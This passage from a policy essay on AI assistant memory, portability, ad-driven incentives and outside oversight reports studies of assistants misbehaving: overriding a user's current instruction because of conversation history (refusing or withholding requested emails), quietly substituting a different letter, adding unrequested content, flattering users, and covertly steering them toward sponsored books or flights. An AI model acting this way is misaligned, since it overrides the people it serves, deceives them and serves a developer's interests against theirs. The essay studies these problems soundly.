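3. She asks Claude to plan her week, and Claude requests her deadlines.
4. The service checks that she has allowed this and returns the new date.

Alternatively, each assistant could keep its own memory and let other assistants query it, or the assistants could sync part of their memory to a central store. With any of these designs, Ruth could leave ChatGPT without exporting anything, and a newcomer could serve her well on the first day.

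Memory services of this kind exist, but they have little data to work with. The Social Science Research Council examined five in 2025 and found that none could read the conversations saved in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. They stored only what users deliberately gave them. The Council saw no technical obstacle, because MCP already lets users authorise access, and concluded that the only barrier was that AI companies didn't permit it.

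To change this, Moure and colleagues recommend a standard "memory server profile", which would define what a memory service offers, which fields a record contains and how consent works. The standard would include security rules from the start, like the one that American banks and financial apps developed to share account data. They would also use existing data rights as fully as possible. If independent memory services still failed to become widely used, they suggest penalties for developers that lock in context, including treating the forced use of a developer's own memory as illegal tying.

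Tying means making customers who want one product take another with it. An American court would first ask whether memory and the assistant are separate products. OpenAI could reply that memory is part of a good assistant, as a contact list is part of a phone. In the Microsoft case of 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the automatic ban on tying did not apply to software built into an operating system, and required a comparison of the harms and benefits instead. The best evidence that memory is a separate product would be a thriving market for independent memory services, but Moure and colleagues want to use the penalty where no such market has appeared.

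Incentives are a deeper problem, and the brief itself calls them the key challenge. Working out what matters in thousands of Ruth's messages takes OpenAI computing time and research. If Claude can read the result for free, OpenAI has less reason to do the work well. It could send plain facts to the shared store and keep its better insights to itself. A rule could require it to share everything, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it complied.

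Developers would still have some incentive to build good memory, since ChatGPT's users benefit from it even if others can read it too. A developer could also compete on how well it uses context that every assistant has, much as web browsers compete on how well they display the same pages.

### Stanford's design for personal memory

In March 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) held a workshop on such a memory layer with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Stanford HAI's workshop report, *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), describes the design in more detail than Moure and colleagues do.

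A context store holds readable entries, each with a date, a source and a level of confidence. When an assistant requests information, one component checks what the user has allowed, another selects only the few entries needed for the task, and a log records who read what. If Ruth asked a travel assistant to plan a trip, it would get her dates and diet, but not her employer's figures.

The design also keeps facts a user has declared separate from a model's inferences about her, and lets her see and correct both. Without this separation, a wrong guess that today would stay in one assistant could spread to others. Gemini might infer from one receipt that Ruth loves heavy metal and save that to the shared store. Claude, ChatGPT and a music app could then all treat it as something she said.

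Earlier attempts to give people their own data stores, which some projects called "pods", attracted few users. Stanford HAI attributes this to the difficulty of hosting a pod and the lack of apps that could use one. People also had to keep adding data by hand, and old preferences remained alongside new ones. Language models could remove much of this work. An assistant can record preferences mentioned in conversation, detect conflicts with older ones, and interpret permissions such as "share my maths grades but not my English ones".

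Stanford HAI wants the system's trustworthiness to depend on rules the software can enforce rather than on companies' promises. But the software can't control what happens to an entry after an assistant has read it, and better models don't solve that problem. If Ruth stops trusting an assistant, the software can refuse its next request but can't make it delete the address it has already read. For that, she still depends on the developer's promise or on a law.

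Users could also become locked in to the memory service itself. Stanford HAI warns that switching costs will rise if a few model developers end up running the memory layer. The same could happen with an independent company that holds users' context for several assistants, and a break-in there would expose more than a break-in at any one of them. Lock-in would be limited if users kept their context in plain files, in a published format, that they could copy to another host. But this would also make users more responsible for security, and some may not keep backups.

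The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is continuing the work with the Human Context Protocol, a common method for assistants to exchange context that the user has authorised. It needs the large developers to adopt it. MCP spread quickly, and OpenAI and Google both agreed to support it, but it gave their assistants access to other companies' data, whereas sharing context would mean giving other companies access to the memories their own assistants hold.

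### What portability has achieved elsewhere

Phone numbers are the most encouraging precedent. Until 1993, an American business that changed carriers lost its toll-free number, which it might have printed on every advertisement and package. The economist Brian Viard found that once businesses could keep their numbers, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free service, relative to contracts without it. Customers could therefore gain without switching, because AT&T now risked losing them. If users could take their context with them, AI developers might similarly offer established users higher usage limits or fewer advertisements.

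But a phone number works as well with the new carrier as with the old one. Ruth's context might arrive 60% or 90% intact, and she wouldn't know which until something went wrong. That uncertainty could keep her from switching even if the import would have gone well.

Open banking is closer to the proposals for shared memory, since it gives outside companies continuing access to a customer's account data with her consent. Moure and colleagues describe how American companies developed a common standard largely by themselves, while European and British regulators forced banks to share the data. Tania Babina and colleagues found that investment in financial technology companies rose after countries adopted open banking policies. In Britain, consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small businesses used it to find new lenders. Most of this came from new services that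 people used alongside their existing bank accounts. Shared memory might likewise do more for specialised apps, such as a travel planner that knows Ruth's diet, than for rivals trying to replace ChatGPT.

Bank data is also much easier to standardise than user context. A payment has a date, an amount and a recipient, and two banks will record it nearly the same way. Two assistants might describe Ruth's relationship with her boss differently, and both could be right.

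The GDPR's own record is weaker. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, companies around the world now offer downloads, but direct transfers between companies remain rare. The group had predicted in 2024 that the supply of portability would exceed demand. The Social Science Research Council doubts that Europe's portability rights have made consumers or producers better off. It argues that users won't carry files from one service to another, and that new products won't appear unless developers have direct access.

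Low use of downloads doesn't prove that people are locked in or that they don't care, because for most services there has been nowhere else to use a downloaded archive. Someone who exported years of posts from a social network could reread them, but she couldn't bring her friends to a rival network. A new assistant can use an old chat history within a day, and the user's friends don't have to switch too. The Data Transfer Initiative saw more interest in early 2026, when people were changing assistants in response to the news and both developers and internet commenters were explaining how to transfer their data.

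## Will an assistant that knows its user act for the user or for its developer?

Ruth will rely on advice she can't easily check, whichever assistant she chooses. Say she asks ChatGPT for a hotel near her client's office in Lisbon. ChatGPT reads her calendar, remembers that she sleeps badly in noisy rooms and suggests a place at €160 a night. After the trip she will know whether the room was quiet, but probably not that ChatGPT passed over an equally quiet hotel at €120.

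Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. A principal hands a task to an agent, such as a travel agent or financial adviser, who has other interests and knows more about the work. An assistant has no financial interests of its own, but its developer trains it, writes its instructions and collects the income, so Ruth is in effect delegating to OpenAI. The risk is *steering*, which means shaping what a user sees or chooses so that it benefits the developer or a paying third party.

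Ruth's context helps ChatGPT find a hotel that suits her. It also gives her a reason to stay with ChatGPT even if its advice gets worse.

### Who pays for the advice?

With a subscription, the user is the customer. OpenAI earns more from Ruth if she renews, so it wants her to be satisfied. But because she pays a flat fee, OpenAI also saves money whenever it answers her with a cheaper model. She may also be satisfied with bad advice. If ChatGPT tells her that a weak report is excellent, she may be happier to renew than if it had pointed out the mistakes.

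Advertising gives the developer a second customer, the advertiser, who wants Ruth's attention and eventually her money. An ad below an answer can leave the answer honest. But a complete answer gives Ruth little reason to click the ad, so a developer that depends on ad clicks for revenue has less reason to make its answers complete.

Commissions create the sharpest conflict, because the developer earns only if the user buys, and it may earn more from one seller than from another. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee didn't influence product results, but it counted the use of Instant Checkout as one factor in ranking merchants that sold the same product. A merchant that paid the fee could therefore rank above one that didn't.

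If Ruth's firm buys Copilot for its staff, Microsoft has to please the firm. This can work in her favour, since a company with a thousand employees can test the product and negotiate its terms, which Ruth can't do. But Ruth's interests and the firm's differ when she asks Copilot whether to accept a smaller raise or look for another job.

Most developers combine several kinds of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising alongside subscriptions, business products and usage fees. By the end of August, less than 200 days after their launch, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is under $1 a year for each of OpenAI's more than a billion weekly users. For now, OpenAI would lose more from a scandal that drove subscribers away than it could gain by earning a little more from advertisers, but this could change if advertising keeps growing.

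### What the developers say they do

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT ads in the United States in February 2026 and has since expanded the test to many other countries. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see ads, but Plus, Pro, business and education users don't. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and that advertisers will not see conversations.

Both promises still allow OpenAI itself to use the conversations. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model works out what a user wants over several turns, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. If a user accepts personalised ads, the system can also draw on past chats and memory. Users can switch this off, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, and ads are then based only on the current conversation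 and basic details such as general location. Users on the free plan can also remove ads altogether by accepting fewer messages and tools. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics, and it did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

The advertising is also moving closer to the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad talk to a chatbot that a business has paid for. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes an ad format with images and better tools for measuring what ads achieve, both added in October. Once advertisers can trace purchases to conversations, they will pay most for the conversations that lead to purchases, and the developer's incentives will start to resemble those of a seller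 on commission.

Google puts ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. In October it extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google still doesn't use the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos to target ads by default. But *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google's revised privacy policy has an exception for people who connect this content to a Google service with personalised ads. The change dates from 16 October, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole*. Someone who lets Search read her hotel booking to get restaurant tips may then see ads based on that booking. If she later disconnects Gmail, details that Google has saved in her search history may remain there. A Google DeepMind job advertisement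 suggests that Google also plans to show ads in the Gemini app based on users' conversations there, according to Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and ads on Facebook and Instagram from that December. It excluded subjects such as religion, health and politics, and at first it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. People elsewhere who used Meta AI couldn't opt out. Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot, its consumer assistant, since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. Bing and MSN, which can draw on Copilot activity, also carry ads.

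By contrast, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think*, a statement from February 2026, that Claude would carry no ads, sponsored links or product placement. It therefore has no ads to target using people's chats or memories, and it relies on subscriptions and business contracts for revenue. The promise isn't permanent, since Anthropic said only that it would explain its reasons if it ever changed the policy.

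### How far can an intermediary steer people?

Search engines provided the first good measurements. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for pushing rival shopping services down its search results and displaying its own in a prominent box. Google disputed the Commission's analysis of how much this mattered. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested the effect of such changes without Google's help, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before people saw them. More than 80 volunteers used it for five months of ordinary searching, making about 57,000 queries in all.

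They wanted to estimate *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm. An experiment can try only some of the possible changes, so it gives a minimum:

*performative power ≥ top result's usual share of clicks − its share after the platform moves it*

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When ads or shopping boxes also appeared above the results, the loss was 66%. The volunteers could still scroll down to the better link.

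A conversation gives an intermediary more ways to influence a user than ranking a list does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle title that they would actually receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot that used one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

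| How the experiment promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

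Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so position alone had little effect here, unlike in the Google experiment. People click the first search result because checking it takes seconds, but they choose a novel by what it is about, which the chatbot could discuss. All five models did this about equally well.

Only 22% of people in the persuasion group noticed any bias, and that share fell to 15% when the chatbot hid its intentions. Participants also didn't seem to regret their choices. About a third of people in every group kept their book when offered $1 for it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that proportion dropped by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

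This may be partly because the steering did them little harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others, and no company had paid to promote them. A company with a poor or overpriced product needs sponsorship more than one whose product people would buy anyway. The experiment can't show how many people would have accepted a worse book.

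A test with flights comes closer to that situation. A study of 23 models found that most would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price if the operator, the company deploying the model, gently nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on twelve models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment, and closely reproduced the central result. The most effective defence it tested, a user request of about thirty tokens, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero for two OpenAI models.

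So a weak instruction from the operator can redirect a recommendation, but a short request from the user can reverse the effect, at least when the steering comes from a prompt. Ruth might protect herself by asking for a table of every suitable hotel with its price. But she would have to suspect something first, and the table wouldn't help if the developer had removed the cheaper hotel from the results the model reads.

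In all of these experiments the researchers did the steering, and they didn't catch a developer doing it. OpenAI states that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. The experiments measure what a developer could do if it broke such a promise.

### Does knowing the person make persuasion stronger?

The bookselling chatbot nearly tripled sponsored choices compared with the search page, even though it had no long record of its customers. The evidence is mixed on whether years of memories would make an assistant even more effective at steering users toward sponsored products, and the larger study suggests they would not.

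Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and other colleagues had already tested personalisation in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would move towards its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

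The 81% figure compares a personalised GPT-4 with an ordinary person, so it combines the effect of the personal facts with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. The margin of error is also wide, from 26% to 161%.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) had a far larger sample of almost 77,000 people, who talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more so. Personalisation moved opinions by less than one percentage point on average. The most persuasive models worked by making many factual claims, and those claims were less often accurate.

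For politics, the second study deserves more weight because it isolates the effect of personalisation and its sample is more than 80 times as large. It also changes which developers should worry us, because any developer can train a model to persuade, even without a long record of its users. The developer with the most user data therefore has no obvious advantage.

But neither experiment gave a model a chat history like Ruth's. A few lines about someone's age and party reveal much less than a year of her worries about work. In shopping, context can also affect what the assistant promotes, as well as how well it argues. If ChatGPT knows that Ruth's employer pays for her hotels and that she books late, a developer earning commission could have it suggest expensive rooms to her and cheap ones to a student, and neither would need much persuading to book.

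Researchers could test this with people who have used an assistant for a year. They could randomly assign whether the assistant can use its stored memories of each person when it recommends products, then compare how many people in each group choose a sponsored product.

### Flattery without a sponsor

An assistant can also fail its user when nobody has paid for anything. One example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when that makes its answers less accurate. It comes partly from training on people's ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and later said this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. It also noticed that memory sometimes made the problem worse, although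 it had no evidence of a broad effect.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, distinguishes three forms of the problem. The assistant might confirm the wrong date when Ruth misremembers a contract's deadline, claim to remember a conversation she mentions that never took place, or take her side when she describes a quarrel with her sister, regardless of what happened.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that reread the old chats, across three memory systems and five models. The models with a memory system were more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from conversations. A likely reason is that extraction removes qualifications. Ruth may have spent half an hour weighing whether a supplier was overcharging her, and the saved memory may read "Ruth thinks the supplier overcharges."

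If that is right, better memory software could solve part of the problem without making an assistant forget anything. It would also mean the long chat files discussed in the last section are safer to carry to a new assistant than a short summary.

Other results vary by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at writing the profiles. Information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. The paper also found that the more information a model had about someone, the more it tended to echo that person's point of view.

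Personalisation can also make an assistant more sympathetic but less likely to agree. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalised and ordinary answers from nine models. When people asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But personalised answers were less likely to accept people's framing of their problem. An assistant that knows Ruth might comfort her about the argument with her sister and then ask whether it was really about money.

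Memory therefore doesn't make every assistant flatter its user, and warmth alone isn't disloyal. The developer's interest becomes a problem when flattery raises ratings or renewals, because the developer then has a commercial reason not to correct it.

### When the user changes her mind

An assistant with a long record can make the opposite mistake and hold on to what the user used to want. A user in China asked an assistant for one last image prompt. The assistant listed everything she had asked for that day, said she had announced several "final" attempts, called this procrastination and refused. Another assistant turned down a technical request because the user had once mentioned sleeping badly.

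*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of assistants drawing on a shared history or interfering with what users had decided. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for an assistant letting its accumulated picture of a user override her current instruction without her permission. The reports show that people run into this problem, but not how often.

To see when it happens, Yang had six models hold ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. In most of the conversations, the executive defended the decision or wavered about it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In the rest, the executive came to regret it, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. The executive never explained the change of mind.

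GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro each did so in 44. GLM-5 wrote it in 34, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four. Kimi usually refused outright, while Claude usually held the message back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When Yang made the same requests with no earlier conversation, the five models in that test wrote all 130 messages, so the history, not the request, led models to refuse or hold the message back.

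The cooperative models weren't always faithful. DeepSeek added unrequested content, mostly apologies and self-blame, to 29 of its 44 messages. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 responses contained that email. In another 45, the model withheld the email, and 36 contained one saying the company would only pause or delay its plans to go public. GPT-5.4 wrote that version in 13 of its 15 runs.

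Yang then tested what people do with such a letter. In an online role-play, 360 Americans worked with an assistant on a letter supporting a start-up, later decided to withdraw their investment, and asked for a letter cancelling it. Each participant got one of six scripted versions of the assistant's replies.

| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a letter suspending the investment | Sent nothing |
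|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation | 88.3% | – | 11.7% |
| Objects, citing the user's earlier reasons | 46.8% | – | 53.2% |
| Objects without citing them | 55.0% | – | 45.0% |
| Openly resists | 59.6% | – | 40.4% |
| Asks whether the user wants its opinion first | 60.7% | – | 39.3% |
| Writes a suspension letter without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

When the assistant objected openly, many people didn't act, but anything they sent carried out their decision. When the assistant quietly substituted a different letter, it changed the decision, and participants rated it no pushier than the assistant that simply obeyed. Of the 45 people who sent the wrong letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

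The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even with the obedient assistant, 43% of participants ended up preferring suspension, so many of them weren't committed to the decision the role-play had led them to. They also couldn't edit the letter themselves, and no real money was involved. Someone cancelling her own investment might read more carefully.

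A little resistance can also be useful. If Ruth spends an hour explaining why she can't trust a contractor and then asks for a contract with him, a good human assistant would ask what had changed. Claude's usual response in the first scenario was close to that, except that it withheld the document until the user answered. Yang accepts resistance only when the user has permitted it, and cites a programmer who told an assistant never to write complete code because he wanted to learn. He was delighted when he later asked for some and it refused.

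All of this happened within single conversations, and Yang notes that nobody has yet tested the effect with memory that lasts across conversations. Stored memories could weaken the effect, since a saved fact has less influence than an hour of argument, or strengthen it, since the user may have forgotten that the assistant has the fact.

### Would users punish a disloyal assistant?

The usual reply to these worries is that a developer that betrays its users will lose them, and this has some support. Many users left ChatGPT during the boycott of early 2026, and Anthropic is betting that people will choose an assistant because it has no ads. A developer that hopes to serve a user for ten years also has more to lose from one bad hotel recommendation than a website that user will visit once.

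But the reply assumes that users notice, and that they can afford to leave. Steering pays when:

*extra income per user > share who notice × share of those who leave × profit from keeping a user*

Suppose steering earns a developer $5 per user, and each user it keeps is worth $100. About 22% of people noticed the persuasive bookseller. If the same share of users noticed the steering and half of them left, the developer would lose $11 per user and would earn more by being honest. If switching costs kept most of them in place and only a tenth left, it would lose $2.20 per user and still profit from steering. The dollar amounts and leaving rates are invented, but whatever a user is worth, steering is more profitable when fewer of those who notice it leave.

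In the earlier switching example, Ruth would tolerate a loss of up to $3.33 a month, so she would stay with an assistant that steered her to more expensive hotels at a cost of $3 a month, even if she knew exactly what it was doing. If 60% of her context transferred, her limit would fall to $1.83 and she would leave. Portability rules therefore discourage some steering, as rules against steering would.

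Concern for its reputation restrains a developer most when users can see what it is doing. Users can see ads, and Zou's respondents said they would pay to avoid sponsored answers. But OpenAI reported in March that its ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. That might mean the ads are harmless, or that people dislike them too little to act. In the search experiment, reversing the order of Bing's results barely changed how many people kept using it, which suggests that users may tolerate a drop in quality even when leaving is very easy.

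Developers' earlier statements don't protect users much either. Salvi and colleagues recall that companies now experimenting with ads in chatbots once called such ads "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

### Labels and separate systems

Disclosure is the remedy developers have adopted most widely. OpenAI and Google both label their ads. But labels may do little when the persuasion happens within the conversation. In the bookselling experiment, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with a warning at the start and a label on every promoted book, a difference that could be due to chance.

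An ad below the answer is different because the model doesn't argue for it, so the label only has to show which part of the page a company paid for. Sponsored Agents are closer to the experiment, since the user talks with a persuasive chatbot and knows that it has a sponsor. But she also knows that the chatbot represents one seller throughout the conversation, whereas the participants thought they were talking to a guide to the entire catalogue.

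Separating ads from answers probably protects users more than labelling the ads does. OpenAI says it runs ads on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. If so, the model has no sponsor to favour. But outsiders can't confirm the separation from the answers alone, and it doesn't cover other commercial interests, such as a developer's own shopping service.

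Developers have also begun to separate ads from memory, but unevenly. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a ChatGPT setting that lets users decline to have memory used for ads, so that ads are selected only from the current topic and a few basic signals. Google leaves Gmail out of advertising until someone connects it to a service with personalised ads, whereas Meta offered no such choice. Many people who connect Gmail, however, will be thinking of benefits such as restaurant tips rather than of ads.

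Keeping memory separate from ads is also harder than a switch makes it look. If ChatGPT remembers that Ruth is vegetarian and recommends a vegetarian restaurant, that detail is now part of the current conversation. OpenAI lists personalised replies among the signals it uses when personalised ads are on, so to honour the "off" setting it has to keep such details from reaching the ad system through its replies.

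This kind of separation protects users' privacy more than it keeps the assistant loyal to them. The bookseller persuaded people without a record of their lives, and personalisation added little in the largest study of persuasion. So a developer could cut its ad system off from every stored memory and still steer users effectively.

### A legal duty of loyalty

The law requires lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) proposed similar duties for online companies that people have to trust with sensitive information. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) went further, proposing to bar companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

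The idea was mostly meant for social networks, but it suits assistants better. An assistant gives advice and acts on instructions, much as a human agent does, whereas a social network displays other people's posts. Under such a duty, OpenAI couldn't let a commission lead ChatGPT to recommend the €160 hotel, however it labelled the recommendation.

Khan and Pozen (2019) raise the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that earns its money by selling access to its users can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. A court would have to either outlaw the business model or interpret the duty to users so loosely that it changed little. This problem is serious for a company funded by advertising but smaller for one funded by subscriptions, so the duty might mainly push developers from advertising towards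 subscriptions.

Nobody has tried it on assistants. US Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act in 2018, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. Congress didn't pass it then or when he reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. Its loyalty rule applied mainly to uses of data that caused material harm, and an extra €40 a night might not have counted as material.

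A narrower rule might be easier to enforce. Since the end of 2012 Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commissions on new retail investment advice. A regulator could similarly ban commissions that vary with what an assistant recommends. It then wouldn't have to prove that any particular recommendation was bad.

Yang's experiments raise a complication that the loyalty proposals don't address. A duty to serve Ruth's *best interests* could encourage a developer to build an assistant that overrules her because it supposedly knows her better than she currently knows herself. Yang would give a permissible current instruction priority over an old profile. If a document departs from what the user asked for, the assistant should say so outside the document and get her approval. Asking permission to comment lowered the share of people who sent their letter from 88% to 61%, so Yang would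 reserve checking for important decisions.

### Training and testing for loyalty

Developers already train their models against flattery, and researchers have built tests for it, so this remedy is more developed than the law. But OpenAI's withdrawn update shows the risk of relying on it. The company tested that model and still released it because the users who tried it liked it.

Tests for loyalty have to change one thing at a time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a useful way to test for sycophancy. It puts the same question to a model with no information about the user, with an accurate description of her, and with a description of someone as different from her as possible. If only the accurate description makes the model more agreeable, the model is adapting to her in particular. If either description does, the effect comes from having a profile at all.

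The same method would also detect steering. A tester could open accounts with identical histories, ask the assistant on each to recommend a hotel, and change only which hotel pays the developer. If the recommendations shift toward whichever hotel is paying, the assistant is acting for the developer rather than the user. Testers would need the developer's help to vary the payments. Otherwise, they would have to wait for a hotel's contract to start or end and compare the recommendations before and after.

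This test would miss a bias that is the same for every user. If an assistant always favours its developer's own travel service, its answers will look the same in every account, and the tester will have to find out independently which hotel was best.

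## What does concentrated context do to outside oversight of developers?

A developer has more reason to cooperate with tests for loyalty if refusing would lose it customers. If customers can't easily leave, researchers, regulators and courts have to do more of the checking. Large stores of user context make some of that checking harder, because outsiders can't easily inspect personalised answers, but the stored conversations are also useful as evidence.

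### Lock-in and the threat to leave

Suppose Ruth's firm buys an assistant for its staff and worries that it will reveal one client's figures in an answer about another. Before buying, the firm can ask the developer for test reports. Afterwards it has to watch for leaks itself, which costs money and only pays if it can do something about what it finds. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this situation in three steps:

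1. The developer decides how open its product will be to inspection and how much to spend on *mitigation*, the work that actually prevents harm.
2. The business customer adopts the product if it is as open as procurement rules require, then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. If harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the developer only when there is usable evidence, which is more likely with an open product and a watchful customer.

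The developer offers only the minimum openness required, because any more would only make it easier to catch. The customer monitors because evidence lets it recover part of its losses, for instance by winning compensation or threatening to leave. Burnat and Davidson divide the part it can recover by *1 + s*, where *s* is the switching cost. A switching cost of 1 therefore halves what the customer can recover, and a switching cost of 9 reduces it to a tenth.

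In their worked example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the developer does nothing. Two equations then determine monitoring (*m*) and mitigation (*e*):

*m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + s)*

*e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + m) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6*

The 0.2 is the minimum openness required. Δ is the extra pressure from auditors whose access the developer doesn't control. The remaining probability of harm is 0.6 − *e*.

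| Switching cost | Independent audits (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson call the first two outcomes *proxy compliance*. The developer meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society. Its paperwork looks the same in both rows, so a regulator who read only the paperwork wouldn't notice that lock-in had made the product more dangerous.

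In the last row of this example, audits alone eliminate harm, because a Δ of about 0.42 is enough to do so at any switching cost. Without audits, portability that removed switching costs entirely would lower the probability of harm only to about 0.21.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes part of its conclusion. It assumes that evidence is less useful to a customer who can't leave, so such a customer monitors less. A real firm might monitor more, because it will be exposed to every future failure. The model also has only one developer and one period, which leaves out rivals and reputation. Businesses may already have low switching costs, since many of Ramp's customers added Anthropic within a year.

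Unlike businesses, individuals hardly monitor developers at all. Ruth won't run tests on ChatGPT whether leaving is easy or hard, but other people can find the evidence for her. During the boycott of early 2026, users reacted to news of a Pentagon contract, and the news mattered because they could leave. Lock-in would weaken that reaction even among people who never check anything themselves.

Penalties tied to harm would depend less on monitoring. But the European Union withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, and that proposal would only have made fault easier to prove. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A user harmed by personalised advice may not have the records to do so.

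### Who remembers what happened?

If Ruth complains about advice that ChatGPT gave her in March, OpenAI can look up the exact words, while she probably remembers only the gist. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* treats this difference as a distinct source of power. Both sides were present for the conversation, but only one can reliably recall it and combine it with everything else they have discussed. Economists usually worry about a different problem, in which one side hides information from the other.

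The paper compares the two memories by how long they last, how accurate they are, how easily each side can retrieve them, and how well they connect different parts of a person's life. A company with the better memory can choose which episodes to bring up and present its own account as the true one. The user comes to depend on the company's record, which also accumulates material that makes her vulnerable. Even if the company never exploits this, she may censor herself if she expects it to remember everything.

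These are arguments, and the paper tests none of them. It offers propositions for others to test:

- The asymmetry does more harm in long relationships with high stakes, such as health or money, than in brief ones.
- It affects people more if they have little digital skill or are ill or short of money.
- People feel less watched when they can see and delete what the system remembers.
- Strong data protection law reduces the wider social harm.

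The third proposition would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a random half of an assistant's users a clear view of its memory, then compare how freely the two groups discuss sensitive subjects.

The argument fits current assistants only partly. Ruth can download her chats from OpenAI, so she can have the same transcript OpenAI has. An assistant's saved memories can also be less accurate than her own memory, since they may leave out doubts she expressed. But the transcript doesn't show which emails ChatGPT read before it answered, or what its profile of her contained that day, so she could prove what ChatGPT told her but not why it gave that answer.

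### What a fresh account doesn't show

An outside auditor has a similar problem. If she opens a new ChatGPT account and asks for a hotel near an address in Lisbon, the answer depends on little besides the question. The answer Ruth gets may also depend on her calendar, her dislike of noise and the fact that her employer pays. The auditor could ask thousands of questions this way and never see what ChatGPT recommends to someone with two years of history.

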